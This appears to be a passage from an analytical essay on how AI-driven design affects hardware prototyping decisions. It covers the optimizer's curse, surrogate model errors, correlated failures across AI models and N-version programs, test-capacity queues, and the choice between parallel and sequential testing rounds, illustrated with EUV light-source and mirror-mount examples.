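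Agrawal and colleagues also expect scientists to overrule the model sometimes, because some of its designs may be physically impossible. In hardware, a search that ranks designs only by score can favour the impossible ones.

### Why the top-scoring design disappoints

A design can rank first in a simulation because it is good or because the simulation overestimates its performance. Smith and Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to fall short of that estimate, even if the estimates are right on average.

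The simplest example in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* has three options of equal true value, each estimated with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates overstates the true value by 0.85 on average. With ten options the average overstatement is 1.54, and the paper gives a figure of about 2 for 30 options. These are the m(n) values from the two-stage formula, but here the largest draw consists only of error.

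*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short general proof. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its error, meaning the estimate minus the true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's error. Since the best option's error averages zero, the chosen option's error averages zero or more.

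Picking the highest estimate works better when options really differ in value, but the chosen option still falls short of its estimate on average. In a published correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) raised this expected shortfall from 0.22 to 0.54 for three options whose true values are one standard deviation of error apart. The highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time in that case, so a ranking can be quite useful even when the winner's estimate is badly inflated.

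Suppose the simulation predicts the light source's value in dollars and has no overall bias. At a fidelity of 0.5, the best of 1,000 designs will have a predicted advantage of about $648 million over an average design and a real advantage of about $162 million. With a million designs, the predicted advantage rises to $973 million and the real one to $243 million. The larger pool gives the maker a better light source, but the gap between the predicted and real advantage also grows, from about $486 million to $730 million.

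Smith and Winkler suggest treating each estimate as noisy evidence and pulling it towards what the maker would have expected beforehand. If the distributions are bell curves, the maker multiplies the predicted advantage by ρ², which is a quarter here. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities would come from. For a type of light source that nobody has built, the maker would have to guess ρ.

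Multiplying every prediction by the same number doesn't change the ranking, but it can change how many designs the maker builds. The second-ranked light source is expected to be about $14 million worse than the first, a small gap compared with what the simulation misses about each design. Building the second one is worth about $42 million, twice its cost. But the predictions put the gap at about $57 million, so a maker that takes them at face value will think a second prototype is pointless and will build too few prototypes.

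The ranking becomes unreliable when the simulation makes larger errors on some designs than on others. *WingBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that search for wing designs, uses a *surrogate*, a fast statistical model trained on slower simulations. The surrogate's errors are largest for wings unlike those in its training data, and optimisation tends to reach such wings. The surrogate also lowers a wing's score only for flaws it can detect, so a wing with any other flaw keeps its high score.

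### How large the errors are

Engineers often judge a surrogate by its average accuracy, which can be a poor guide to the quality of its top pick. One such measure, *R²*, is the share of the variation in real results that a model accounts for, where 1 is perfect. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) proves that a surrogate with an R² arbitrarily close to 1 can still rank the worst candidate first, while one with a terrible R² can rank the best first. These cases are specially constructed, so they don't show how often real surrogates go wrong.

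In *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design*, Yeh (2026) measured the error directly for power modules, the packages of chips that switch the current in electric vehicles. A module is a stack of silicon, solder, copper and ceramic layers that expand by different amounts when heated, which makes the stack bend and crack. One detailed simulation of a module took about 2.9 hours. Yeh ran 60 of them, trained surrogates on the results, used optimisers to search for better layer thicknesses and ceramics, and then simulated the selected designs in detail.

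The surrogate predicted warping accurately, with an average error of 0.5%, but it underestimated stress in the ceramic by up to 26% at the edges of the allowed range, where the optimisers had ended up. Yeh added the new results to the training data and repeated the process twice, which cut the error to between 1% and 10%. Even then, none of the confirmed designs had lower ceramic stress than the best of the original 60. The stress figures are only indicative, because they depend on how finely the simulation divides up the ceramic.

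Yeh compared a fast surrogate with a slower simulation, which has errors of its own. The simulation's predictions of warping differed from measurements on a real module by 15% to 34%, depending on the stage of manufacture. For warping, the surrogate's 0.5% error was far smaller than the simulation's, so even a surrogate that matched the simulation perfectly could mispredict how much the first prototype would warp.

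Wing design gives similar results. NeuralFoil is a neural network that predicts the airflow around a wing section, and XFOIL is the slower program that engineers use to check it. *ShapeBench* (2026) cites NeuralFoil's average error in drag as low as 0.37% for smooth flow. But when the benchmark's optimisers searched for the highest ratio of lift to drag, the two programs' results differed by about 9% for the best design and by up to 18% for some others.

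An optimiser can do much worse when nothing limits which designs it can choose. In *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (2026), such an optimiser found a wing with a predicted score 17% better than the alternative's, but the wing's upper surface crossed its lower surface. XFOIL could not reach a solution for 92% of the flight conditions tested, and the median prediction error for the rest was 13%. When the researchers restricted the optimiser to designs where the neural network was confident, the median error fell to 3.5%. *HFORD* (2026), a study of tiny coils for high-frequency chips, uses the term "optimization illusion" for this problem, in which a coil meets its target almost exactly according to the surrogate but misses it badly in a full electromagnetic simulation.

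A surrogate's accuracy also depends on its training data. *Aerodynamic Shape Design Space Exploration with Deep Latent Diffusion Model* (2026) compares surrogates on the wing shapes that an optimiser passed through during its search. One trained on randomly sampled shapes had an R² of 0.20, and one trained on a wide spread of shapes had 0.33. These imply fidelities of at least 0.45 and 0.57, close to the 0.5 row of the light-source table. A surrogate trained on shapes from a generative model gave predictions that the researchers considered trustworthy along the optimiser's whole path.

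A surrogate can also rank designs well when its predicted values are wrong, and a maker choosing what to build needs the ranking more than the values. *Learning-Augmented Optimization for Strategic Two-Echelon Spare Parts Network Design* (2026) tested a surrogate on its optimiser's top candidates. The predictions were less accurate for these candidates and tended to be too low, but the surrogate still ranked them well. The problem was where to stock spare parts, so the result is weak evidence about machines.

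Even a simulation that is equally accurate everywhere ranks the best designs less reliably, because their scores are so close together. If its fidelity is 0.9 across a large pool, its correlation with real value among the top 1% of designs is about 0.54. With a fidelity of 0.5, that correlation is about 0.18. The two-stage formula accounts for this, but not for errors that grow towards the edges, as they did for Yeh's ceramic stress. Suppose the light-source simulation has a fidelity of 0.9 on ordinary designs but misses twice as much about the top-ranked ones. A second prototype would then be worth about $38 million instead of $15 million, and the maker should build it. But the maker should first run the top few designs through its most detailed simulation, which may remove some of the error for far less money.

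### Choosing which experiments to run

AI could also help by choosing experiments well once testing has begun. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested this ability in AI research, not in hardware. They gave 20 AI models eight open-ended tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model. Each model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate coding agent ran the experiments for every model. Each run had up to 40 hours on a single chip. At least two of the 24 human experts attempted each task under the same limits, and the best human attempt on each task served as the standard.

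The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, so it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has improved more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months.

If a model could choose hardware experiments equally well, the maker of the light source might reach the same performance with less than half the testing. The gain may be smaller, for several reasons. Scoring a result in *TasteVal* typically took under ten minutes and involved little noise, while a thorough test of a mirror mount might take three weeks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two models on four of the tasks, the models' efficiency roughly halved, although with so few tasks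 this could be chance. An engineer may likewise have no single score for whether a light source is good enough.

The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from a lucky result. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. In a hardware project, failing to repeat tests could lead a maker to choose a light source because of one lucky result.

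Jaffe and Sherburn also measured something close to fidelity. They gave various models descriptions of 1,173 of the experiments, along with the earlier results from the same run, and asked them to predict the scores. A naive forecaster would repeat the last score, and even a perfect one would be slightly off because identical runs vary. The best models have closed about half the gap between the two, and if the trend continues, models will have closed 90% of it by about October 2030. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. Similar progress in hardware would raise ρ, which would give a maker that already builds two or three prototypes of each new light source a reason to build fewer. But the models in *TasteVal* had at least two earlier scores from the same run, and the maker of a new kind of light source has none until it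 has tested its first prototype.

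## When all the prototypes fail for the same reason

The light-source figures are based on the assumption that each prototype has its own unforeseen problems, so a second prototype can succeed where the first one fails. Suppose instead that a maker builds five mirror mounts of different shapes, and all five start to drift after a month in vacuum because the same epoxy slowly stretches in each of them. The maker has paid for five prototypes and learned little more than it would have from one.

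### Where shared flaws come from

All five mounts might contain that epoxy because the AI model that designed them tends to specify it. The maker can spot this tendency before building anything by counting how many designs in the pool use each adhesive, alloy and type of flexure.

Physics that the simulator leaves out is harder to notice. Suppose it calculates stress and heat but not how glue stretches under a steady load. A softer glue raises a design's score by lowering the stress between mirror and mount, but it may also stretch more over the months. If so, the glue in the top-ranked designs would stretch more than in the average design in the pool, and nothing in their drawings or scores would show it. A simulator can leave out a lot. *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs*, which tests language models in a machine-building game, lists material properties, manufacturing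 processes and tolerances among the things its benchmark omits.

Common parts and materials can also make different designs fail together. If a supplier delivers a bad batch of adhesive, every mount bonded with it may fail, whatever its shape, and the maker might throw away five good designs. Bonding some of the mounts with adhesive from a second batch is a cheap precaution.

Spares work because parts wear out independently, but *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that we can't assume design faults are independent.

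### What correlation does to the best number

Suppose that any two branches have the same correlation, r, between their values. Each value then has a shared part and a part of its own:

average + σ [√r × shared + √(1 − r) × own]

The shared part raises or lowers every branch equally, so picking the best of n branches gains only from the branches' own parts. The expected gain is

σ √(1 − r) · m(n)

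where m(n) is, as before, the expected largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Correlation therefore multiplies the gain from extra branches by √(1 − r), and an r of 0.75 halves it. The expected value of the first prototype stays the same.

For the light source, r is the correlation between the simulation's errors on one design and its errors on another. The gains below assume a fidelity of 0.5 and a cost of $20 million per prototype.

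| Correlation r | Second prototype ($ million) | Third ($ million) | Fourth ($ million) | n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.9 | 24.4 | 15.9 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 34.6 | 17.3 | 11.2 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 24.4 | 12.2 | 7.9 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 15.5 | 7.7 | 5.0 | 1 |

The best number falls from three to two once r passes about 0.33, and to one at about 0.83.

That model suits flaws that make every prototype somewhat worse. A flaw that ruins all of them needs a different one. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a common-mode failure, and that otherwise each branch has an independent 0.4 chance of success. The chance that at least one of n branches succeeds is

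0.7 × (1 − 0.6ⁿ)

A single branch succeeds 28% of the time. The last column of the next table shows the results if each branch kept that chance but failed independently of the others.

| Branches | At least one success, with the shared risk | At least one success, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 28% |
| 2 | 45% | 48% |
| 3 | 55% | 63% |
| 5 | 65% | 81% |
| 10 | 70% | 96% |

Adding branches cannot raise the first figure above 70%. The shared risk makes little difference to a maker that builds two prototypes, but it removes much of the reason to build ten. In Nelson's fighter example, a 30% chance that every design is poor would cut the value of the third prototype from $11.5 million to about $8.1 million. That is less than its $10 million cost, so the Air Force should build two instead of three.

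Reducing the shared risk can help more than adding branches. If the maker cuts it from 30% to 10%, at least one of three branches succeeds 71% of the time. With the risk at 30%, no number of branches could raise that above 70%.

### Programs that fail together

The best-known experiment on shared design flaws comes from software. In *N-version programming*, several teams separately write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. This works best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random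 inputs and compared its output with that of a trusted version.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed together, and on two of those inputs eight did. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), 127 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program, and in the preliminary analysis every shared fault involved students from both universities. For example, four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, but rounding can make the two comparisons disagree in borderline cases. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, or that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common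 ones. They didn't blame the written requirements, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. It used 23 models in five coding systems to write the program in three languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the acceptance tests. At least two of these 48 failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the failures came from one geometry mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, several programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several coding systems.

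A majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst trio failed on 419 inputs, compared with more than 10,000 for the worst single program. Voting removed most of the unusual mistakes but could not remove a mistake that most of the trio shared.

Someone who builds prototypes can test all of them and needs only one to work, so shared errors do less harm than they would in a vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Someone who could test every answer would therefore do much better than the best model, even though the models' errors were correlated. But a model can get a multiple-choice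 question right by luck, and it is much less likely to design a working mirror mount that way.

### Models that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong answers each, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often. The errors of more accurate models were also more similar, even across different companies and architectures.

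*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If these figures stand in for r in the light-source table, n* stays at three with the human range but falls to two with 0.77. The comparison is rough, because the human range comes from other research. Some correlation is also unavoidable in forecasting, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

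Researchers disagree more about open-ended tasks, which are closer to design because they have many acceptable answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 meaning identical. Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82. They warn that combining several models may not bring real variety.

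Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that two answers to the same question will look similar on this scale even if their ideas differ. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. The original pairs did so about two or three times as often, so some of the effect remains, but it is smaller than it first appeared. Neither paper measured how varied people's answers to the same questions would be. Terwiesch and colleagues did compare GPT-4's product ideas with students' ideas, and found an average similarity of 0.41 among GPT-4's and 0.22 among the students'. At least 80% of that gap remained after they had a language model rephrase all the ideas, so writing style wasn't the main cause.

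### How far the results apply to hardware

Given these studies, AI-designed prototypes will probably share flaws, but none of the studies measures r for real machines. The 30% common-mode risk is only an illustration. In the software experiments, the shared failures affected roughly one input in a thousand or fewer, because the programs had already passed 200 tests. A new mirror mount hasn't passed any physical tests when the maker orders it, so its shared risks could be much larger.

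Hardware also has sources of shared failure that those experiments lacked. A programmer can run the actual program, but a mount's designer has to rely on a simulation until the first prototype exists. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a redundant system. They add that hardware engineers search for common failure modes and change the designs to avoid them, rather than trusting independent designs to remove common faults.

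Similar designs don't always share a flaw. If every model gives a mount three flexures because three is the right number, the similarity does no harm. Similar answers are therefore weaker evidence of a common-mode failure than identical mistakes are. *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs*, the nearest evidence to hardware, trained a small language model with rewards from simulated tests. The best machines improved, but the model mostly adjusted the positions and supports of parts and rarely found a different mechanism. A maker that trains its design model against its own simulator may likewise get better mounts that are all of one kind.

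### Making the branches differ

The simplest remedy is to take designs from different companies' models, which can help when one model doesn't share the others' weakness. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, none of the accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed on any input. But models from different companies can still fail in the same way. There were 158 pairs of programs from different coding systems in which both programs sometimes failed, and in 87 of those pairs the two failed on exactly the same inputs. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) links shared wrong answers to how differently two models generate their answers, which may predict shared failures better than which companies made the models. Even a completely different model won't prevent failures caused by a bad batch of glue or an effect missing from the simulator.

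A second simulator helps only if it includes different physics. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier project that tried to avoid shared errors by writing the requirements in three specification languages, but the same person wrote all three, so they were independent only in form. Two simulators that solve the same equations have the same weakness. For example, Yeh's surrogate for power modules closely reproduced the simulation's predictions of warping, including their errors. For the mount, a crude calculation of how the glue stretches would be more useful than a second, very precise calculation of stress.

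Prototypes that use different physical principles are the most likely to fail for different reasons. Suppose the maker already has three light sources of one type, with the 30% shared risk and 0.4 chance of success used above. A fourth of the same type raises the chance of at least one success by 6.0 percentage points. A fourth of a different type, with a separate 30% risk, raises it by 6.3 points, even if its chance of success when that risk doesn't occur is only 0.2, half that of the others.

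Pursuing different methods of separating uranium was a much better hedge for the atomic bomb project than trying five kinds of centrifuge would have been. According to Scherer, gaseous diffusion and centrifuges seemed the two most promising methods in December 1941. The centrifuges proved intractable, and the government cancelled their production plant in November 1942. Gaseous diffusion worked and, together with electromagnetic separation, produced the material for the Hiroshima bomb.

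The maker can also look for variety within the design pool. Asking a model for unusual answers has some effect. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors in the style of a poet known for startling imagery, or told models to avoid the answer most models would give, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 34% of the answers they could classify. But the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly. The ideas that AI misses may also not be very good. Terwiesch and colleagues found that the further a human product idea was from the nearest AI idea, the less likely customers were to say they would buy it.

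A firmer method is to set a rule for what the maker builds, such as that no two prototypes may use the same adhesive. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 light sources in the pool belong to a different family from the rest. At a fidelity of 0.5, the best of those 100 should be about $35 million worse than the best of the other 900. The second-ranked design in the whole pool is only about $14 million worse than the first. But if its correlation with the first is 0.75, building it is worth about $18 million, less than its $20 million cost. If the best design from the other family has no correlation with the first, building it is worth about $33 million, so the maker should build it instead of the second-ranked design, even though it looks worse.

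### Whether competition would supply the variety

Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, argue that companies working separately will choose projects that are too alike. In their model, two teams compete, and the one with the better result wins the whole prize. More similar projects have more correlated results, and more unusual projects cost more.

Suppose a working light source is worth $100 million and each of two teams has a 0.4 chance of building one. If both succeed, each has an even chance of getting the $100 million. If the teams use the same approach and succeed or fail together, the chance that anyone succeeds is 0.4, and each team expects $20 million. If one team switches to an independent approach with the same odds, the chance that anyone succeeds rises to 0.64, and each team expects $32 million. The switch creates $24 million of value,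 but the team that makes it receives only half of that. If switching costs $15 million, the team won't do it, even though society would gain.

Dasgupta and Maskin reach the same conclusion in a version where projects either succeed or fail, and where unusual projects are less likely to succeed instead of costing more. Their result depends on unusual projects having some such disadvantage. If choosing a different project only lowered the correlation, the teams would make their projects as different as they could, which would also be best for society. Cheap AI design could therefore encourage variety by making unusual designs less expensive to draw up. But if competitors all use similar models, they may end up with similar designs without meaning to.

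A maker that runs both projects receives the full $24 million, so it has a good reason to pay for the switch. It is more likely to have the problem Scherer warns about, an organisation's preference for certain technical approaches. It can correct for this by assigning different principles to its teams, while rival companies would have to coordinate to do the same.

### What one failure reveals about the rest

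Correlation also lets the maker learn about untested designs from each test. If r is 0.75 and the first light source turns out $100 million better than the simulation predicted, the maker should expect an untested design to beat its prediction by $75 million. If r were zero, the maker would learn nothing about the untested design from the first test.

A maker can use this to decide when to stop. At the earlier figures of $100 million for a working light source and $20 million per prototype, a design is worth testing if its chance of success is at least 20%. With a 30% risk of a shared flaw, the first prototype has a 28% chance. If it fails, the probability of a shared flaw rises to 42%, and the next design's chance of success falls to 23%. After a second failure, the probability of a shared flaw is 54% and the next design's chance is 18%, which is below the threshold, so the maker should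 stop testing this family of designs. If each design instead had an independent 28% chance, the maker should keep going.

The maker gains much more if the first test shows what the shared flaw is. If the glue stretches, an AI system can replace it in every design for almost nothing. In the example above, testing one design at a time and stopping after two failures has an expected profit of about $10 million. That would rise to about $44 million if the first test always revealed any shared flaw, the maker could remove it from every design at no cost, and the maker could keep testing until a design worked. This fits Scherer's finding that the case for running projects in sequence is stronger when early projects improve the chances of later ones.

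Real tests don't always reveal why a prototype failed. A drifting mount may have bad glue, a weak flexure or a loose sensor. The clearest way to check the glue is to build two mounts that differ only in their glue, but any other flaw in the design would probably affect both. A maker that can afford only a few prototypes therefore has to choose between varying the designs widely, so that at least one is more likely to work, and varying them slightly, so that a failure is easier to explain.

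## Why limited testing can favour fewer prototypes and more rounds

A maker that can afford to build five mirror mounts may have only one vacuum chamber to test them in. The calculations so far include the cost of each test, but no limit on how many prototypes the maker can test. If the maker can't test everything it builds, the extra prototypes wait in a queue, and it may do better to build one or two at a time and use each result to improve the next design.

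### What evaluation capacity consists of

Evaluation capacity depends on test stands, measuring instruments, people who can interpret the results, and the hours each prototype has to run. The scarcest of these sets the limit. With three chambers and three-week tests, the mount maker could test 52 mounts a year. But if its only measurement specialist needs two weeks per mount to set up the test and work out why the mirror drifted, the limit is 26, and adding a fourth chamber won't raise it.

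Running hours are often the scarcest testing resource, because some faults take a long time to appear. Slides from a 2023 NASA workshop describe a chip qualification test that runs three lots of 77 chips for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, and allows no failures. The large sample helps catch rare faults, but if one chip in a hundred were going to fail, all 231 would still pass about 10% of the time.

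STAT T&E COE (2013), a US military centre for test methods, gives the example of a drone that must fly for an average of 100 hours between failures. Under its "three times rule", testers fly the drone for 300 hours and accept it if it fails no more than once. If failures occur at random, a drone that averages 100 hours has about a 20% chance of passing, and one that averages 200 hours has a 56% chance. A short test therefore rejects many good designs, and telling two good designs apart takes even more testing.

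Testing several copies at once can shorten this time. Reliability Analytics' *MTBF Test Time Calculator* treats ten units running for 10 hours each as equivalent to one unit running for 100 hours, provided that failures are random and nothing wears out. By the three times rule, showing that a gas pump runs for 10,000 hours between failures takes 30,000 hours of running. That would take more than three years with one pump, or about four months with ten copies. Comparing five designs this way would require 50 pumps and 50 places to run them.

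Testing more copies of a prototype doesn't reveal wear that takes longer to appear than each test lasts. If the glue in a mount starts to stretch after a month, ten mounts that each spend three days in vacuum will all look fine.

### Building faster than the maker can test

The mount maker with one chamber can test about 17 mounts a year. If cheap designs lead it to build 24 a year, it will still get only 17 results, and seven mounts will be waiting after the first year. A mount built then will wait 21 weeks to be tested. After two years, the wait will be 42 weeks.

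Queues form even when the maker builds fewer prototypes than it can test, because prototypes arrive irregularly and some tests overrun. In the simplest queueing model, where arrivals and test times both vary at random, the average wait is the average test time multiplied by u/(1 − u), where u is the share of time the chamber is busy.

| Share of time the chamber is busy | Average wait before a three-week test |
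|---|---|
| 50% | 3 weeks |
| 80% | 12 weeks |
| 90% | 27 weeks |
| 95% | 57 weeks |

Raising utilisation from 90% to 95% doubles the time from finished prototype to result, from 30 weeks to 60. Real schedules are usually less random than this, so waits are shorter but follow the same pattern. Harvard Business Review's *Six Myths of Product Development* (2012) warns that 5% more work can take 100% longer, and reports that the average product-development manager keeps staff and equipment busy more than 98% of the time. At one drug company, scientists waited three to four months for the results of animal tests that took little more than a week. The testing department kept itself fully booked because the company judged it by how fully it used its resources.

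Prototypes built as a batch must still be tested one after another if they share a single chamber. If five mounts arrive together and each test takes three weeks, the results come in after 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 weeks. The first test might reveal a weak flexure that an AI system could correct in an afternoon, but the maker has already built the other four mounts with the same flexure and cannot improve them between tests.

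Building ahead makes more sense when fabrication is slow. Suppose a mount takes eight weeks to make and three to test, and redesign takes no time. If the maker starts each mount only after testing the last one, the test chamber sits idle for eight of every 11 weeks, and four results take 44 weeks. If it makes four mounts at once, it has all four results after 20 weeks. Starting a new mount every three weeks delivers the fourth result just as soon, keeps the chamber busy, and lets the fifth and later designs use the results available by then.

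### How many to test in each round

Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (2001), in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, work out how to divide tests into rounds when test stands are plentiful but time is costly. An engineer has N candidate designs, and a test shows for certain whether a design is the best one. Each test costs c, and each round adds a delay cost of cτ (a single symbol), however many tests it contains. Testing every design at once takes one round but wastes the most tests, while testing one at a time wastes the fewest tests but can take many rounds.

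If all the candidates are equally likely to be the best, the cheapest plan starts with a large round and makes each later round smaller by cτ/c candidates. The number of rounds is the whole-number part of

1/2 + √(1/4 + 2cN/cτ)

although the last round that this formula counts can turn out to be empty.

If 20 mounts cost $500,000 each to build and test, and each round costs $1 million in delay, then c/cτ is 0.5 and each round should have two fewer mounts than the one before. The formula gives five rounds, but the last is empty, so the maker should test eight mounts, then six, then four, then two, stopping once it finds the best. On average it tests 13 mounts in two rounds and spends $8.5 million. Testing all 20 at once would cost $11 million, and testing them one at a time would cost $15.75 million on average.

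AI could change either cost. The table compares a 40% cut in the cost per mount with a 40% cut in the delay.

| Change | Cost per mount | Delay cost per round | c/cτ | Mounts in each round | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.5 | 8, 6, 4, 2 | $8.5 million |
| Cheaper mounts | $300,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.3 | 10, 7, 3 | $5.8 million |
| Shorter rounds | $500,000 | $600,000 | 0.83 | 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 | $7.6 million |
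| Both | $300,000 | $600,000 | 0.5 | 8, 6, 4, 2 | $5.1 million |

With cheaper mounts, the best plan builds ten in the first round instead of eight, which is half of all the candidates. With shorter rounds, it builds six in the first round and adds a fifth round. If the costs of a mount and a round fall by the same proportion, the best plan doesn't change, because it depends only on their ratio.

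Fast redesign is a difficulty for the "build more" view. AI makes the first design cheap, but it also speeds up redesign, which is part of the time between one round of results and the next. If free design removes a share s of a prototype's cost, and fast redesign removes a share d of a round's length, then c/cτ is multiplied by (1 − s)/(1 − d). Larger batches become worthwhile only if s is greater than d. For the mirror mount, most of the cost is in machining, bonding and testing, so s is small. d may be larger, especially if engineers now spend weeks revising drawings after each test.

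Loch and colleagues describe industries that moved in opposite directions. Once drug companies could make and test compounds at a tiny fraction of the old cost, they went from perhaps five or ten compounds per round to hundreds or thousands. For carmakers, computer simulation and direct printing of parts brought more of a gain in speed, which favours quick rounds of a few designs each.

In the model, a larger pool makes the search harder. With 1,000 equally likely mounts instead of 20, the first round would grow from eight to 62, and the maker might need about 31 rounds. But the model assumes that only one design will do and that the maker has no information about which one it is. A maker with a useful simulation would rule out most of the pool before the first round. Screening can also shrink that round. If the simulation gives one of the 20 mounts a 50% chance of being the best and can't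 separate the other 19, the maker should test that mount alone in the first round, which reduces the expected total cost from $8.5 million to about $5.6 million.

Testing parts separately saves even more. If a mirror mount has three possible flexures, four adhesives and five sensors, testing each part on its own takes at most 12 tests, but there are 60 combinations if the parts must be tested together. Loch and colleagues caution that this advantage shrinks a great deal if even one function depends on all the parts. Mirror drift is such a function, since the flexures, adhesives and sensors all affect it. A maker could reject weak flexures and poor adhesives separately, but would still need complete mounts to measure drift to a nanometre.

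### Slow rounds and fast ones

The 2023 ranking model by Agrawal and colleagues, in which an innovator tests the most likely candidates first, also compares parallel and serial testing. Serial testing is more profitable when delays don't matter, because the innovator can stop at the first success, but parallel testing becomes more profitable when each test takes long enough. Innovators can also spend money to speed up tests, which helps serial testing more because its delays add up from one test to the next.

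This leads to two stable ways of working. In the *slow-parallel* regime, tests take a long time, so the innovator runs several together and has little reason to speed them up. In the *fast-sequential* regime, tests are quick, so the innovator runs them one at a time and has good reason to make them quicker still. Better AI predictions may move an organisation from the first regime to the second. But switching requires new equipment and reorganising the work, so Agrawal and colleagues think an organisation could stay in the slow-parallel regime even when the fast-sequential one would be more profitable.

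The new light source for an EUV machine shows when one plan might become more profitable than the other. As before, a working source is worth $100 million and each prototype costs $20 million. We also assume that each design has an independent 0.4 chance of working, that each month of delay costs $2 million, and that the maker keeps building prototypes until one works. The table gives the expected profit, excluding the cost of the first round's delay, which is the same for both plans.

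| Length of a round | One prototype per round ($ million) | Two per round ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 47.0 | 36.4 |
| 3 months | 41.0 | 34.1 |
| 6 months | 32.0 | 30.8 |
| 9 months | 23.0 | 27.4 |

Building one prototype at a time is better if a round takes less than about 6.7 months. If a round takes nine months, four of them spent on redesign, an AI system that redesigns the source overnight will cut the round to five months, and the maker should switch from two prototypes to one. But if fabrication and testing take eight of the nine months, the round will still take at least eight months with the AI system, and the maker should keep building two.

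Cheaper prototypes have the opposite effect. If free design also lowers the cost of each prototype from $20 million to $14 million, the dividing line drops to about 4.7 months. With five-month rounds, both plans then have an expected profit of about $50 million, so the effects of cheap design and fast redesign almost cancel out.

Long fabrication times therefore restore much of the case for building prototypes in parallel. In Nelson's fighter example, each prototype takes 20 months. Scherer calculates that building up to three prototypes one after another would lower the expected cost to $80.4 million but raise the expected time to 65.7 months. If each month costs $1 million, the expected total is $146.1 million, compared with $137.3 million for building three at once.

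### Spreading trials over several periods

A maker can test prototypes in batches, rather than all at once or one at a time. Scherer compares plans with one to four equal-sized batches of the long-shot experiments described earlier, where each experiment has a 1% chance of success. Each batch takes a year, and the experimenter stops after any batch that produces a success.

| Periods | Trials per period | Most trials | Trials expected | Chance of success | Expected time (years) |
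|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 108 | 108 | 0.662 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 87 | 174 | 123 | 0.826 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 74 | 222 | 126 | 0.893 | 1.70 |
| 4 | 66 | 264 | 127 | 0.930 | 1.92 |

With four periods instead of one, the experimenter is prepared to run more than twice as many trials but can expect to run only about 17% more, because an early success usually makes the later trials unnecessary. The experimenter also needs fewer test stands, because fewer trials run at once.

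Most of the gain in profit comes from the second period, and a third and fourth add little. This holds even though Scherer assumes that failures teach the experimenter nothing about the remaining candidates. The lesson for a hardware maker is to keep enough money and time for a second round, even if that means a smaller first one.

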